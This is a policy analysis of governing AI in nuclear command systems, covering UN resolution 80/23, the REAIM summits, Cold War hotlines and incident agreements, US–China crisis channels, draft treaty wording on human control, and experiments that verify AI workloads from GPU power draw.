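No existing forum brings together the countries that would have to discuss AI and nuclear stability. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and took no part in SIPRI's regional workshops. South Korea and Japan can coordinate with the United States, but North Korea stopped answering the inter-Korean hotlines in April 2023. Perry World House sees no sign that North Korea wants to slow its development of nuclear-capable missiles and other delivery systems.

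One narrow channel between North Korea and the US military has remained usable. In October 2024 North Korea's army used it to give notice by telephone of construction work near the border, saying it wanted to avoid an accidental clash. South Korea or the United States could try to use the channel to explain a cyber accident, but there is no known agreement on how North Korea should respond.

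## The UN resolution and the summits on military AI

All nine nuclear-armed states, including North Korea, belong to the UN General Assembly. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). None of the nine voted for it, although five had already promised some form of human control. Governments had been arguing about that promise since early 2023, mostly at summits on military AI to which Russia was not invited.

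### A sentence dropped and restored

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the first took place in The Hague in February 2023. There, the United States presented a draft Political Declaration on military AI. The draft repeated the promise in the three-power paper of 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

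The final declaration of November 2023 left that sentence out, after the United States consulted its allies. The remaining text set out voluntary guidelines on matters such as testing, training and legal review. More than 50 governments endorsed them, including France and the United Kingdom but not China, Russia, India or Pakistan. Leaving the sentence out probably made the declaration easier to join, because the sentence had no practical meaning for governments without nuclear weapons and some of them objected to it on principle.

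The sentence appeared again in the Blueprint for Action, the document of the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024. The drafters added that the promise did not prejudice the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. About 60 governments endorsed the blueprint, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint. Two months later, it agreed on the narrower sentence with the United States.

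*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the organizers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of about 85 governments signed the declaration, including France and the United Kingdom but not China or the United States. The United States had proposed the sentence on human control at the first summit and accepted it at the second.

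### What resolution 80/23 asks

Mexico led work on the UN text and began consultations in July 2025. Its delegate presented the draft to the First Committee on 30 October and stressed that it created no new process and would cost the UN nothing, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta were the other main sponsors. All six states have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Kazakhstan and Kiribati were sites of nuclear tests. Ten more states co-sponsored the draft, seven of them Latin American.

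The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs:

1. It demands that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI.
2. It urges the nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies and doctrines to that effect, and to put them into practice. These should also rule out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. States would report on their measures voluntarily, without prejudice to national security.
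3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

The resolution is not legally binding, so the word "demands" has only political force. But its first paragraph is broader than any promise a nuclear-armed state has made. Even the three-power formula covers only actions critical to a decision on nuclear use. The resolution covers the whole command system, with or without AI, so it would apply to Russia's Perimeter even if Perimeter contains no machine learning.

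The second paragraph covers fewer states. In UN usage, "nuclear-weapon States" normally means the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could argue that the paragraph is not addressed to them.

### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for it

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the eight opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) dates the vote to 6 November, but France's explanation after the vote is dated 31 October. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Central African Republic had joined the opponents, according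 to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text does not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | Neither mentioned this text in the statements it made on other nuclear drafts on 30 October or 3 November |
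| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasoning of the other nuclear-weapon states |
| India | Abstained | The subject needs more discussion, AI could improve NC3, and a whole technology should not be stigmatized |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text overlooks risks outside NC3 and differences in how states manage and disclose their systems |

The reasons attributed to China, Pakistan and Russia come second-hand from *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). Accepting Russia's argument would in effect give it a veto, because the five recognized nuclear powers work by consensus in their own forum.

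In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, speaking for all three Western powers, rejected the resolution and immediately repeated their 2022 formula. This shows that the Trump administration still stood by the formula in October 2025, although American announcements about the dialogue with China have not used it.

Their complaint about the text is partly fair. The resolution mentions opportunities from AI, but only for verifying and advancing disarmament. It does not acknowledge that better software might prevent a false alarm. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that nuclear-armed states also wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. The United States also objects to UN rules on AI in general. It voted against a companion resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024, and warned of a "global governance regime".

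India abstained, but in explaining its vote, its delegate said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). An explanation of vote is weaker than a published doctrine, but this is the closest India has come to an official commitment on AI and nuclear weapons. That leaves Russia, Israel and North Korea as the only nuclear-armed states with no clear public position, and all three voted against the resolution.

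Several governments without nuclear weapons also wanted changes. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Switzerland also abstained on a paragraph about malfunctions and intrusions, which it thought confused general digital risks with problems specific to AI. The distinction matters because hackers could break into a command network even if it used no AI.

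Egypt voted for the resolution but had the opposite complaint. It regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition on disarmament to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had then chosen to "turn their back". Mexico would face the same trade-off in any new version. A sentence on the benefits of AI in early warning might win over Japan and India, and would test whether France and the United Kingdom meant what they said. But to support it, governments that want to abolish nuclear weapons would have to welcome improvements to the systems that command them.

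### Does the promise make nuclear use look legitimate?

Some non-nuclear states object to any human-control pledge. They regard all use of nuclear weapons as unacceptable, and the treaty banning the weapons makes it illegal for its members. To them, the pledge seems to imply that a nuclear launch is responsible as long as a president, rather than a machine, decides on it. The three-power formula adds to this suspicion because it calls decisions to use nuclear weapons "sovereign", as if they were an ordinary right of governments.

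The objection is also that nuclear-armed states can gain diplomatic credit by presenting human control as progress while they enlarge their arsenals, and that meetings on human control take time away from disarmament.

The sponsors of resolution 80/23 tried to answer this in the text. It opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and its first three operative paragraphs all apply "pending the total elimination" of the weapons. It also states that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. Zimbabwe relied on this reading in explaining its vote for the resolution "not as a license for any use or threat of use".

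Another reply is that states can set rules for handling a danger without approving of it. Chile, Malaysia and New Zealand want nuclear weapons abolished, but they have long asked nuclear-armed states to take theirs off high alert, and few people take that request as an endorsement of nuclear war. An accidental launch would also kill just as many people whether or not a pledge made deliberate launches look more respectable.

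The disclaimers seem to have persuaded most doubters. On the day it adopted 80/23, the Assembly also voted on its annual resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The two texts received 118 and 119 votes in favor, but 45 states voted against the treaty resolution and only nine against the one on AI. Japan opposed the treaty resolution but abstained on the AI one. By focusing on AI, Mexico seems to have softened some of the usual opposition without losing the support of disarmament advocates.

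The objection is harder to answer when nuclear-armed states make the pledge. Their statements usually do not promise to eliminate the weapons, and a joint declaration by the five recognized nuclear powers would probably repeat the word "sovereign". Non-nuclear states could reasonably welcome Mexico's version but not the five powers' declaration.

### The wider UN talks

The companion resolution, 80/58, covers military AI in general and drew far more support. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom co-sponsored it, so their reluctance over 80/23 was more about nuclear command than about the UN discussing military AI. Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against both resolutions.

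Resolution 80/58 set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to all governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Bruun and colleagues see the exchanges as a step towards the dedicated and inclusive process that UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in a June 2025 report. In the same report, he urged every state with nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, would decide on their use. Only 31 governments had sent him their views on military AI, compared with 73 contributions from states to his 2024 report on autonomous weapons. Many governments may still be forming their views, which makes early agreement on the harder nuclear questions unlikely.

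### The Rome Declaration

The most ambitious recent text is the Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace, though the people who adopted it cannot commit any government. More than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders adopted it on 16 July 2026, at an assembly convened around an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV. The declaration calls for meaningful human control, more time for leaders to decide, better crisis communications and fail-safe reviews of nuclear forces. It also calls for a treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems.

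A treaty would go well beyond resolution 80/23, but governments could interpret the word "reckless" to suit themselves. A state that put a vision model into its warning system would say that it had decided carefully and tested the model well. Drafters would have to replace "reckless" with a list of prohibited uses or required safeguards.

This is close to the criticism the European Leadership Network published eleven days later. Its commentary welcomes the declaration's political momentum but argues that the declaration's value depends on whether governments and companies turn its principles into practical safeguards. At a minimum, leaders would have to know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and have the time and authority to ignore them. An officer could check whether a briefing met the first two conditions, but software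 cannot provide the third, because the time available depends mainly on missiles and alert levels. The commentary therefore also recommends lower alert levels, and suggests that states begin by voluntarily exchanging information on how they apply human control and by giving advance notice of exercises involving autonomous systems.

Meanwhile, militaries continue to adopt AI. In prepared remarks for the assembly, published by the Arms Control Association as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quoted a March 2026 statement by the current head of US Strategic Command. The commander described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse large streams of data. A year earlier, his predecessor had spoken mainly of future use. Because the command also does non-nuclear work, the new statement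 does not show which nuclear systems use AI, if any.

### What each forum can decide

| Forum | Who attends | What it can decide | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Non-binding resolutions by majority vote; reports and meetings | All nine are members; none voted for 80/23 |
| Geneva exchanges on military AI | All governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups | Nothing binding; participants share views | Open to all nine, though four voted against the resolution that set them up |
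| UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons | Parties to a convention on conventional weapons | Elements of a possible agreement, by consensus | All except North Korea are parties, but nuclear command is outside its subject |
| REAIM summits | Invited governments, companies and experts | Voluntary documents that each government may endorse or refuse | Four endorsed the 2024 text; two signed in 2026 |
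| 2023 Political Declaration | Governments that endorse it | Voluntary guidelines and exchanges of practice | Includes France, the United Kingdom and the United States |
| UN Security Council | Five permanent and ten elected members | Binding decisions, subject to a veto | The five recognized powers are permanent members |

The General Assembly can adopt a resolution over the objections of nuclear-armed states, but it cannot make them apply it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, therefore treats resolution 80/23 as a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Mennesson and Harjani are more hopeful because the resolution gives later talks a common reference point and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. The resolution's third paragraph also encouraged treaty meetings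 to discuss the subject. The 2026 NPT conference did so, but the specific wording on human control was dropped during drafting.

Governments can accept stronger wording at the REAIM summits because nobody has to sign, but those that dislike the wording stay out. The 2024 blueprint remains the widest endorsement of the three-power formula, but Russia, China and India have not joined it.

A treaty on human control would bind only the states that joined it, but the Security Council could impose the obligation on every UN member. The Council has held three formal meetings on AI and security, in 2023, 2024 and September 2025. South Korea called the most recent one for an exchange of views, with no decision planned. A binding resolution would need nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which include Russia.

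## Hotlines and rules of conduct from the Cold War

Proposals for AI hotlines and codes of conduct borrow from agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union made between 1963 and 1989. One agreement gave the two leaders a direct way to exchange messages, and others set rules for how ships, aircraft and troops should behave near each other. None of them limited weapons. They are attractive models because both superpowers signed them while still preparing for war, but it is harder to show that they made war less likely.

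### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its reports home by commercial telegram. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* quotes Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled praying that the messenger would "not stop to chat on the way with some girl". The United States proposed a direct link that December, and the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963. The Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organization, describes this hotline as the first exception to a stalemate in Cold War arms control.

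Under the memorandum of 20 June 1963, each government had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its head of government, according to FAS. The link was a teleprinter cable with a radio circuit as backup. It carried text rather than speech, which left a record and gave translators time. Operators sent test messages every hour to find faults before a crisis. The memorandum did not define an emergency, require either side to reply or set up a body to review how the two sides used the link. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step".

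In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the aircraft were joining the Arab–Israeli war. Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (2021) cites such reassurance about fleet movements, and the hotline's use in the 1973 war, as evidence of its value. The hotline could correct misunderstandings, but it could not settle a dispute that both sides already understood. Leaders also used it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but Soviet troops stayed for nine years.

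The newer cyber link has a similarly mixed record. In autumn 2016, President Barack Obama used it to tell Putin that the laws of armed conflict applied to cyberspace. In *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain*, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) consider the effect uncertain, partly because nobody had established whether Russia's intrusions into state election systems came before or after the message.

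Christian Ruhl suggests in Lawfare that an AI hotline could follow both the 1963 memorandum and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. The 1971 agreement is more specific about when to call: each side must notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with that system, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. This duty does not depend on the technology, so it would also apply to an AI warning system. But if the software confidently labelled a civilian rocket as a missile, the officers might not consider the object unidentified and so might not call.

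### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, Soviet and American warships routinely harassed each other. The destroyer USS *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships on consecutive days in May 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed in 1968 after flying low past an American carrier. The two navies wanted to keep watching each other without losing ships and crews.

The agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 25 May 1972 requires ships to keep clear of the other side's formations and forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes. A ship that shadows another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision and must not manoeuvre in ways that hinder or endanger it. Pilots must approach with caution and may not perform aerobatics over the other side's ships. Each side also gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger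 navigation or aircraft. The negotiators considered fixed minimum distances, but the two navies never adopted them.

After an incident, each navy sends its account through the other country's naval attaché. Naval officers from both countries then review the year's complaints at an annual meeting. During the Cold War these meetings were private, so neither side had to win a public argument. A captain who behaved recklessly could also expect his own admirals to hear about it.

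Historians usually cite more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the early 1980s. The figures are rough because navies kept many details secret and may have changed what they considered serious. Better relations could also explain part of the fall, since the agreement was a product of détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s. Ashford (2021), in *Reality Check #1*, credits confidence-building measures with helping to prevent conflict, but notes that the calmest periods of the Cold War had both détente and such measures. Their separate effects are therefore hard to identify.

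Relations were bad again in the early 1980s after the invasion of Afghanistan, yet the number of incidents apparently stayed well below its earlier level and the navies kept meeting. This is partial evidence that the agreement had some effect of its own, but it did not stop deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to pass through its territorial waters.

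The agreement also left out two things that matter for AI. It has no rules for encounters between submerged submarines, which both navies wanted to keep secret. And it doesn't cover uncrewed craft, since it applies only to "manned" military aircraft and to warships with a commissioned officer and a disciplined crew. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. *Uncrewed but Confident*, in War on the Rocks, points out that this would have violated the agreement if the drone had had a crew.

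### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

The Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, signed on 12 June 1989, extended the approach to all the armed forces in peacetime. It covers four kinds of conduct: straying into the other side's territory, using lasers, hampering the other side's forces in areas that both have designated for special caution, and interfering with command-and-control networks. The last three are covered only if they could injure people or damage equipment.

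The agreement gives commanders radio frequencies and standard phrases for contacting each other on the spot. If one side thinks the other is interfering with its command network, it may tell the other side, which must stop if it finds that its activities are the cause. A joint military commission meets to review incidents and compliance.

That procedure is close to what the United States and China would need if an AI agent strayed into a military network. The receiving side only has to check its own operations and stop the interference, without admitting to anything. But the drafters were thinking mainly of electronic jamming, where the source is usually nearby, and an agent that quietly collects passwords may never meet the threshold of injury or damage. The agreement's record also offers little guidance, because it took effect in January 1990, when the Cold War was ending and there were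 fewer confrontations to prevent.

### The United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to many of the same measures with much less success. They set up regular military maritime talks in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008. In April 2014 both joined the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of signals and safety procedures. The code advises commanders not to aim weapons or fire-control radars at other ships, but has no complaints procedure. Later that year the two defence ministries agreed on rules for encounters at sea, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft.

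War on the Rocks finds that Beijing rarely uses its crisis links with Washington in a real crisis. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach Chinese officers who would talk to them. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Washington sought a call to manage the crisis, but China's defence minister refused. His ministry said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere, treating the call as something Washington had to earn.

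China also has less reason than the Soviet Union had to make encounters safer. The Soviet and American navies shadowed each other around the world, so both benefited from safer conduct. Most US–China encounters take place near China, and Beijing would like American ships and aircraft to leave, but rules that make their missions safer may also make them more frequent. War on the Rocks adds that the two governments would often disagree about who caused an incident, because China may regard the Taiwan Strait and much of the South China Sea as its own, while the United States insists on its freedom to sail and fly there.

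Incidents have risen and fallen more with politics than with the rules. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. For much of that time, China had suspended the maritime talks in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to reopen military talks, as Lawfare notes. The Pentagon then reported far fewer such intercepts, although the written rules had not changed.

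Officials have also tried to prepare for more than accidents. In October 2020, US and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a Crisis Communications Working Group. Zhou, in *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, found it unusual that they discussed "crisis" rather than "accidents". But to communicate well, each side must also interpret the other's actions correctly. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a maritime dispute to reassure China. The Chinese team thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and harder to hit.

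### A rule for undersea vehicles

Several proposals would extend older rules of conduct to uncrewed and machine-learning systems. A report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) recommends amending US–China agreements to cover uncrewed systems, though it acknowledges that successful confidence-building measures have been rare. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a forum for sharing information about the deployment of machine-learning systems.

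Missile submarines are the hardest case for such rules. Su and colleagues cite claims that China is developing an "Underwater Great Wall" of vehicles that could wait at chokepoints, expose enemy positions and even ram targets. A direct counterpart to the 1972 rule on shadowing might read:

> An uncrewed underwater vehicle shall stay at least five kilometres from any submerged missile submarine of the other party, and shall not follow it.

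This rule would work only for states whose submarines had already lost the secrecy it was meant to protect. To obey it, the vehicle has to detect the submarine and recognize its type, which is the ability that the submarine's owner fears. If the vehicle comes too close, the submarine's crew may not notice, and if they do, a complaint would reveal where the submarine was.

A rule based on places avoids some of these problems:

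> Each party shall list areas off its missile-submarine bases, and the other party's uncrewed underwater vehicles shall stay out of them. A vehicle that is in a listed area, or cannot rule out that it is, shall surface when it receives an agreed sound signal. After a complaint, the vehicle's owner shall present its recorded track at the next annual meeting.

Suppose China lists an area off its submarine base on Hainan and an American survey vehicle strays into it. Chinese microphones on the seabed would have a fair chance of hearing the vehicle because the area is small and close to shore. A quiet vehicle could still get through, but China could detect intrusions more reliably there than in the open ocean. If it complained about every intrusion it detected, however, the United States would learn how well the microphones work.

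China then sends the signal, and the vehicle surfaces and shows its markings, which identify its owner. But a vehicle that stays submerged could be on a spying mission, could be a faulty American vehicle, or could belong to Japan, which has not signed the rule. China could at least treat it with more suspicion than one that had surfaced.

A machine would avoid certain coordinates more reliably than it would recognize a submarine, and engineers could test this in advance. Navigation is the weak point because satellite signals do not reach a submerged vehicle. If the error in its estimated position grows by 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, the estimate could be wrong by two kilometres after 400 kilometres. A vehicle that has strayed into the area may calculate that it is still outside and fail to respond to the signal, so the second clause covers vehicles that cannot rule out being inside.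 The American navy would have to program a margin of error that widens as the vehicle travels.

The machine could also follow the rule too literally and wait just outside the boundary for a submarine to come out. If the listed area is a half-circle with a radius of 50 kilometres, its outer edge is about 157 kilometres long. If each vehicle can hear a submarine two kilometres away in either direction, about 40 could watch the whole edge. With a radius of 200 kilometres, the United States would need about 157 vehicles, but the area would be 16 times as large. Washington would probably see an area that large as a Chinese claim to control international waters.

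Navies gained little military advantage from the dangerous seamanship restricted by the 1972 rules, but under a large exclusion area they would lose a chance to track the other side's nuclear weapons. The smaller area is therefore easier to agree on, and it might stop a stray survey vehicle from causing a nuclear alert. It would do little to protect the submarines once they had left port.

### When confidence-building could work for AI

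Lonergan uses the Cold War record to assess the new US–China dialogue and incident channel. She sees an opening because both governments want the military advantages of AI but worry about its role in decisions on nuclear weapons. She warns that the technology and the political setting differ from those of the Cold War. For example, China also judges AI by whether it threatens Communist Party rule, so the two sides may want to discuss different dangers.

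In her 2018 article, published under the name Erica Borghard, she and her co-author explain how such measures reassure a rival. They make military activity easier to see, limit activities that look threatening, keep communication open in a crisis, and establish a routine so that departures from it are noticeable. This can work only if both sides believe they could stumble into a war that neither wants. The measures must also keep up with changes in technology and policy.

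Europe's rules on military exercises began modestly and tightened over time. The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in 1975, provided for at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. By 2011, the successor document required 42 days' notice for exercises with 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. An AI agreement could begin just as modestly, but it would have no equivalent of tanks to count. Borghard and Lonergan quote Herbert Lin, a cyber policy specialist, who points out that cyber forces can deploy with few visible signs and that rules of the road "do not cover intent". A military AI system could pose the same problem. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) likewise expect Cold War measures to fail unless governments adapt them to present conditions.

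Critics object that these measures let a rival look responsible without changing anything. During the Cold War, some officials feared that an announced exercise could hide a surprise attack. Complaints about US–China talks are usually milder. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, recalls past efforts that turned into airings of grievances or collapsed over unrelated issues. CNAS (2026) replies that talks can be worthwhile without ending the rivalry, because at best they can keep AI from causing a crisis and help leaders stop one from getting worse.

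Russia's preparations for its full-scale invasion of Ukraine support both sides of this argument. Moscow described its troop movements in early 2022 as exercises, and the European rules did not stop them. But those rules also required a state to explain unusual military activity within 48 hours if another state asked. Ukraine asked and Russia did not answer, which was one more warning. China had no such deadline when it refused the American call in 2023, so its silence was much harder to interpret. If states had to acknowledge any message on the AI channel within an hour, even without explaining anything, silence would be more informative.

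## Why limits on AI in nuclear forces are hard to agree and verify

Governments would find it much harder to check whether a rival's warning centre has installed a machine-learning model, or whether officers there could still overrule the model, than to check whether the rival answered a call within an hour. States also disagree about what counts as AI and what counts as human control. Most of these problems have partial solutions, but they work best for the launch order, which most governments already want humans to control, and worst for warning and advice, where armed forces are more likely to use AI.

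### What counts as AI

A treaty on warships can set limits by tonnage, but AI has no comparable measure. Su and colleagues warned in March 2025 that a limit based on a model's technical characteristics could soon become outdated, because AI is advancing quickly and models are becoming more efficient. A limit on "military AI" is no easier to define, because publicly available models can be adapted for military use. In 2024, the Chinese armed forces built an intelligence analysis tool from a language model that Meta had released to the public.

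Arms control negotiators have dealt with difficult definitions by agreeing on openly artificial rules. New START counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Negotiators could similarly list the command-system tasks that software may not perform, without deciding which software is AI. They would have to revise the list as command systems changed.

### What counts as human control

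The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to always keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Other governments promise less or use different terms.

| State | Stated position | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for all critical actions, including those that inform the president (2022) | Which actions are "critical" |
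| France and the United Kingdom | Human control and involvement in the same range of actions, and enough time for leaders to decide (2022, jointly with the United States) | How much involvement is enough |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Whether warning and advice are part of the decision |
| Russia | No pledge; the commander of its missile forces called replacing humans in the decision "currently impractical" (2024) | Whether this will change as the technology matures |
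| India | Only a political council can authorize use (2003); humans will make any decision on use (2025) | How far software may shape the advice the council receives |

Much depends on how "critical" is defined. Suppose software discards 99 per cent of the echoes that a radar picks up. An American official could say that the critical action comes later, when officers assess what is left. A sceptic could answer that the software has already determined what they can assess. For conventional weapons, the United States applies a looser standard that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Software in a radar that serves both nuclear and conventional forces could fall under both standards.

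Britain and France share the American wording but approach human control differently in other settings. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Britain has said that human involvement will vary with the weapon and the circumstances. In January 2025, the French defence ministry's ethics committee stressed responsibility, asking for clear chains of command whatever functions AI performs. A French warning system could meet that standard if a named officer answered for it, even if the officer couldn't explain its output.

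Russia would be the hardest country to bring into a common definition. Sergei Karakaev, its missile commander, gave a practical reason for keeping humans in charge: the technology was not yet "fully studied and worked out". According to Su and colleagues, Russia has also argued in the talks on autonomous weapons that it is inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement", which a definition would have to settle.

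One way around the dispute is to specify what a person must be able to do. Pugwash, an international organization of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, gathered 20 specialists in Rome in July 2026. Its summary, *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), sets conditions for meaningful control similar to the European Leadership Network's, such as the time and authority to reject the software's advice. It adds that decision-makers must understand the system and have access to an independent assessment. A military could test most of these conditions in an exercise by feeding a false warning into the system and watching whether the officers ask for a second source. Time is again the hardest condition to meet, even though the three Western powers promised in 2022 to give leaders enough of it.

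### Testing a one-sentence ban

A simple treaty ban might read:

> No party shall allow artificial intelligence to make or inform a decision to use nuclear weapons.

The ban covers a radar filter that uses machine learning to separate missiles from birds, weather and satellites, because the filter informs the decision. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, early-warning sensors in the US command system already use simpler forms of AI. The United States might therefore have to remove working software on the day it joined. An older filter with hand-written rules would remain legal even if it made more mistakes.

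A second system combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single estimate of the probability of an attack. The ban also covers this system, and is more justified here because one model that processes every feed can make the same error on all of them. But the ban would also prohibit a harmless version that only alerts officers when two sensors disagree.

The third system is a language model that drafts options for the president. The ban clearly applies if the president's advisers use the model during a crisis. Its application is less clear if an intelligence analyst used the same model months earlier to summarize a report on Russian exercises, and that summary later shaped the war plan. The word "inform" has no natural limit and might even cover maintenance. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes opportunities for AI in planning and predictive maintenance,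 and a US Space Force officer quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* wants to use it to plan upgrades and avoid disruptions. If such software estimates how many missiles are ready to fire and the president hears the figure, the software has informed the decision.

The last system sends a launch order automatically when ground sensors detect nuclear explosions and headquarters stops responding. The ban would not cover this system because it follows a few fixed rules and contains no AI, even though the ban would prohibit a useful radar filter.

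Removing "or inform" would free the filter, the merging model and the language model, but the automatic launch order would still escape. A better sentence would not mention AI:

> No party shall operate equipment that can issue an order to use nuclear weapons unless an authorized person gives that order at the time.

The phrase "at the time" prohibits a president from switching on an automatic response and leaving it to run. The word "issue" still allows networks to relay an order that a person has given. The old Soviet Perimeter system would probably comply, because a crew in a bunker made the final decision. The new sentence doesn't limit the other three systems, which would need separate standards, such as requiring a second source for every warning.

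Other proposals would classify the four systems differently. SIPRI's ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems concerns delivery vehicles, so it would cover none of the four. Saltini's thresholds would classify each system by the consequences of its failure. The Rome Declaration's ban on "reckless integration" could cover all four, but each government would decide what was reckless.

### Software that inspectors cannot count

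Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can measure what the photographs don't show. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the two as externally identical, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

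A missile looks the same whether or not AI selected its target, and a state can change the targeting software minutes after an inspector leaves. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) concludes that inspectors in an AI data centre would find "no physical traces distinguishing between permitted and prohibited computations".

Recent experiments suggest that this was too pessimistic. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a processor used in AI data centres. They recorded the current while the processor trained language models, ran finished models (inference) or did unrelated work. A classifier distinguished the three types of work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before. Since the auditor owns the probe, the operator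 cannot simply report false readings. They then tried to disguise training as inference. The classifier still caught most attempts, though one type of disguise often worked until they added a second test.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of processor but trained his monitor only on permitted work. It flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held, a single processor would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year, although one alarm is too few to establish a rate. The method also requires a baseline that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the baseline, the monitor can later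 miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed.

These experiments are a long way from verifying a nuclear command system. They test for training, but a warning system would mostly run a finished model, whether or not a treaty allowed it. Kimpson's monitor might in principle detect a switch to different software. But inspectors would have recorded the baseline in peacetime, and a real or apparent missile attack could put unusual demands on the computers. The monitor might then mistakenly report a treaty violation during a crisis.

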